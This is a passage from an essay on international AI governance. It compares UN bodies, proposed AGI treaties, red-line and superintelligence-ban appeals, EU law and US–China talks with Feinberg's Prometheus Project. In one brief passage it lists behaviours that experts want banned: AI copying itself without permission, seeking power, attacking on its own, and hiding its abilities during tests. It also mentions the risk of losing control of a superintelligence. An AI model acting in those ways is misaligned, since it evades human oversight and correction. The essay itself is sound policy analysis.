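That is limited evidence of public opinion, because people who write to a UN consultation mostly work on its subject. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, people in emerging economies were more willing to trust AI than people in rich ones. Many people in emerging economies may well share their governments' wish for access to AI.

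Governments also disagreed about how to frame the discussion. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted to base AI governance on international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for more than 130 developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement, and neither did Japan or Türkiye, as EJIL: Talk! points out. Access to the technology was the most consistent theme.

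Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). She urged governments and companies to protect children without waiting for a framework that all 193 accept (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). She argued that groups of countries that agree could begin, as they have on climate change.

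The same week, the UN launched a separate body, the AI for Good Global Commission, to widen access to AI and build trust in it. Its around 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but nobody from civil society or universities. Stokel-Walker describes an open letter objecting to this. Sonia Livingstone, who signed it, argued that local organisations are usually the first to hear from people harmed by AI.

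By November governments were disagreeing about the new bodies. The Russian draft that a committee approved by 79 votes to 57 was nominally about supporting the panel and the Dialogue, but it also opposed AI monopolies and called for wider access to the technology, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before anyone had discussed the substance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural.

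Many of the 57 opponents therefore supported some global governance of AI, and the tally is a poor measure of how many governments want rules. EconoTimes reports that Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. An equal seat is worth less to a government that cannot afford to prepare for the meeting or send anyone to it. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

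### Proposals that would go further

In 2025 nine experts made a much more ambitious proposal to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents. The Council can advise and lobby but has no formal power. Jerome Glenn, an American futurist who heads the Millennium Project, a research network, chaired the expert panel, which included Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue.

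They wanted the Assembly to hold a special session on AGI alone. Glenn says governments would agree on an observatory to follow AGI research and give early warnings, and on a system for certifying that an AGI is secure and trustworthy. They would also begin a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves detailed duties to later protocols, and commission a study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI. The obvious model for the agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, though Glenn considers AGI far more complex to manage.

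The public's role in this plan is to write letters. Glenn asks his audiences to write to their presidents and foreign ministers in support of a special session, and to parliamentary leaders in support of national licences for AGI. He does not propose a worldwide ballot or citizens' assembly. He hopes to complete the plan in three years.

He argues that the agreement should go through the UN because a partial one would fail. Mindplex's *The United Nations and our uncertain future* (2023) quotes him as saying that even if the United States and China "do everything right", others might not, so the agreement must be global and somebody must enforce it globally. "Only the UN can do that," he said. The case for a global agreement is persuasive if AGI becomes cheap enough for many countries or companies to build. But the United States and China could each veto enforcement in the Security Council.

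Ben Goertzel, whose recollections recast Feinberg's Prometheus Project as a UN survey, wrote the foreword to Glenn's book on governing AGI. For the book, Glenn asked 55 AGI experts 22 questions, a method closer to RAND's survey of 1963–64 than to the village meetings Goertzel described.

In September 2025 another group asked governments to agree on international "red lines", or prohibitions, for AI and to have them in operation by the end of 2026 "with robust enforcement mechanisms". The more than 200 signatories included ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state. Senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but the companies' chief executives did not, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*.

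The signatories did not say where the lines should be. Many of them had signed an earlier statement that did, asking for bans on AI systems that copy themselves without permission, seek power, carry out cyberattacks on their own or hide their abilities during tests. Leaving the list out probably attracted more names, since people agree more easily on broad goals, such as eliminating poverty, than on specific rules. But governments can't enforce a line until it is defined, and by late November 2026 they had not agreed on any.

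They also had no plan to consult the public. They wrote of "universally unacceptable risks", which suggests that everyone already agrees about them and that diplomats need only write the agreement down. This is probably true of engineered pandemics, but it is less clear for mass unemployment, which they also mentioned, because some people would accept a great deal of disruption in return for cheaper goods and less work.

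In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised an appeal that would give the public much more power. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed the appeal.

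This comes closer to Feinberg's proposal than anything the UN has done. The public could keep the ban in place by withholding its support, and nobody would build the technology while people remained divided. The consensus Feinberg wanted would also have left the world unchanged unless people agreed.

The signatories did not say, however, whose support would count, how much would be enough or who would measure it. If most people in India and Nigeria were in favour and most people in Europe were against, support might be strong by world population but not by number of countries. A company could commission its own poll and announce that the condition had been met. A government would also have to pass the ban before the public could keep it in place.

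A few politicians want to ban superintelligence. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay saying he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The American government has shown no interest in such a ban.

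### Who can decide now

At present, the companies that develop the most capable models mostly decide what to train, and governments differ in how far they can interfere. China requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The European Union has the broadest powers over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task.

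Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, developers must document their general-purpose models and publish a summary of the data used to train them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, order changes and take a model off the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

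These rules apply wherever the developer has its headquarters, so Europeans have some control over American and Chinese companies that want to sell to them. Voters elect the European Parliament, which helped to write the Act, so about 450 million people have an indirect say in the rules. The Commission has much less power over a model that an American company uses only internally in the United States. A developer could also choose not to serve European customers, though giving up such a rich market would be expensive.

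The American federal government has relied more on the companies' cooperation. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. That may deter a company that wants federal contracts, but the effect depends on who is president.

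Four days earlier the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides were due to meet by November. They couldn't agree on a name for the talks, which the White House announced as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government as an "AI Dialogue". Both announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), include a channel for one government to tell the other about serious incidents.

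In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. After Trump met Xi Jinping in China that month, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made using AI. VOA notes that this agreement appeared in no written statement, so outsiders have no text to check either government against.

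The American and Chinese governments govern a little over a fifth of the world's people, but their countries have nine-tenths of the computing power that the UN panel counted. In the General Assembly they have two votes out of 193. If they agreed to limit the most advanced models, the limit would cover most current development of such models, and nobody else would have had a part in the decision.

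They have not yet agreed on anything like that. The closest precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It helped the two governments avoid misunderstandings but didn't limit their arsenals. They signed their first agreement limiting long-range nuclear missiles in 1972.

### The argument over global rules

American officials have repeatedly and strongly rejected UN governance of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

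Part of the objection concerns who would make the rules. Lovelace said that her government would not cede authority to bodies influenced by authoritarian regimes that want "controlled surveillance societies". North Korea and Belarus helped to write the November draft, so this worry has some basis. Americans also couldn't vote out a majority of the General Assembly if they disliked its AI policy, as they can with a president. Dahl, who did not oppose international cooperation, doubted for similar reasons that international organisations could be democratic.

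The administration also expects AI to bring large benefits, and Trump has said he will not permit rules that would destroy its potential. If global rules slowed American companies while others ignored the rules, the most advanced AI might come from a country with less freedom. Competition between national systems also lets people see which rules work, whereas a mistake in a worldwide rule would affect everyone at once.

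These are serious arguments against a world regulator, but they are much weaker against the panel that Lovelace was voting on, because it is not allowed to prescribe policy and so has no authority over anyone. American officials seem to fear what the panel might lead to. Russia gave them some reason for this when it used its draft text on supporting the panel to press for wider sharing of technology. The European Union also complained about that draft.

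Supporters of global governance point out that AI's effects cross borders. About 96 per cent of the world's people live outside the United States and can't vote out an American president, however much his AI policy affects them. Guterres argued in The National that governments and ordinary people will lose influence over the result if AI keeps advancing before countries agree on common rules. Countries that cannot assess a model need shared expertise even to make their own national rules. CNews reports that China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony", although China would also lose a lot from a rule that made the leading countries share everything.

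The American government agreed to warn China about serious incidents, which accepts that some dangers are international, so the two sides are closer on this point than their speeches suggest. But it rejects a forum where other countries could outvote it. Whether talks between two governments are enough depends mainly on how widely the ability to build dangerous AI spreads. As long as the United States and China have most of the computing power, an agreement between them could prevent a lot of harm. If dozens of countries or firms become able to build such systems, Glenn will be right that others have to be included. Even an agreement that kept AI safe would leave everyone else out of decisions about how the technology changes their lives.

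### Feinberg's scheme beside today's arrangements

The table compares these arrangements with the Prometheus Project as reviewers and Feinberg himself described it.

| | Feinberg's scheme | UN panel and Dialogue | AGI, red-lines and superintelligence proposals | Agreements among governments and firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question decided | What humanity should aim for over many generations, and so which technologies to foster or avoid | None; experts assess evidence and governments compare policies | How to manage AGI, what to forbid, and whether to allow superintelligence | What duties developers have, and when governments warn each other |
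| Who takes part | Perhaps hundreds of millions of people, and any group that feels it has a stake | 40 experts; governments, with firms, academics and campaigners present | Governments, under pressure from experts and the public; the public's support is a condition for superintelligence | EU institutions; a president and six firms; the American and Chinese governments |
| How they are informed | Broad public debate | The panel's reports and written submissions | An AGI observatory; scientific consensus on safety | Developers' documents and tests, auditors, and talks between officials |
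| How views are counted | General agreement, in Feinberg's later words; votes, in Branscomb's | The panel seeks consensus; the Dialogue does not vote | By state in the Assembly; no method for measuring public support | Majorities in the EU; mutual consent elsewhere |
| What force the result has | Moral influence; governments might help carry it out | None | Treaties would bind the states that join | EU law is binding; the rest is voluntary or unwritten |
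| Who checks compliance | No one, in the surviving accounts | No one | Certifiers and perhaps a UN agency | The European Commission; external auditors; no one in the US–China talks |

Feinberg wanted people to decide what human life should become, and to judge technologies by whether they led there. The largest difference today is that institutions mostly take the technology as given and ask how to prevent its harms or share its benefits. The UN does tie AI to its Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty and hunger. But governments adopted those goals in 2015 and aimed to meet them by 2030, whereas Feinberg was thinking many generations ahead.

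Narrowing the question to risks has practical advantages. Popper thought that people could agree on evils more easily than on ideals, and the incident channel is evidence for this, since the American and Chinese governments can both want a warning about a runaway system even if they disagree on nearly everything else. A body that deals with risks can also use evidence, but no experiment will show whether people ought to become something else.

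But a long series of acceptable steps can still lead to an outcome nobody chose. The UN panel has drawn attention to chatbots that reinforce whatever their users believe, and to mental health crises and deaths linked to these chatbots. A regulator can act on deaths. But if harmless chatbots gradually replaced most friendships and people came to prefer them, surveys would show satisfied users and no risk threshold would be crossed. Feinberg's original reason for choosing goals early was that people who approve of such a change afterwards have already been changed by it. One of the panel's seven fields covers individual flourishing and autonomy, but the panel may only report how AI affects them, not prescribe what people should do about it.

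The other large difference is who decides. Feinberg wanted individuals and their organisations to choose, with governments at most helping later. At the UN, governments decide and individuals may contribute. The UN's 1,500 submissions are also far fewer than the hundreds of millions of participants in Feinberg's plan, even if some submissions came from organisations with large memberships.

By working through states, the UN has gained the attendance of nearly all the world's governments, which Feinberg's project never had. These include governments that would have shut his agency out. Working through states also makes a citizen's influence depend on her government. A Chinese citizen who wants AI development to stop, or an American who wants the UN to regulate it, has no delegate in the Dialogue who will argue for that.

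Scientists also have a larger role than Feinberg intended. He distrusted his own profession's judgement of the public good and wanted churches and other groups involved from the start. Today 40 experts supply the UN's evidence, a group of nine (including Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel) designed the AGI plan, and scientists would share a veto with the public under the superintelligence appeal. Some of this is unavoidable because AI is hard to understand. Feinberg's objection still applies when experts go beyond explaining what a system can do and judge whether people should want it.

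Compliance mattered less to Feinberg because people don't need inspectors for a goal they hold willingly. But inspectors would be needed if humanity decided to avoid a technology, as he thought it might. The AGI proposals would secure compliance through certificates and possibly an agency. Under existing arrangements, only the European Commission can both examine a developer's model and punish the developer for breaking the rules, and only for models that reach the European market.
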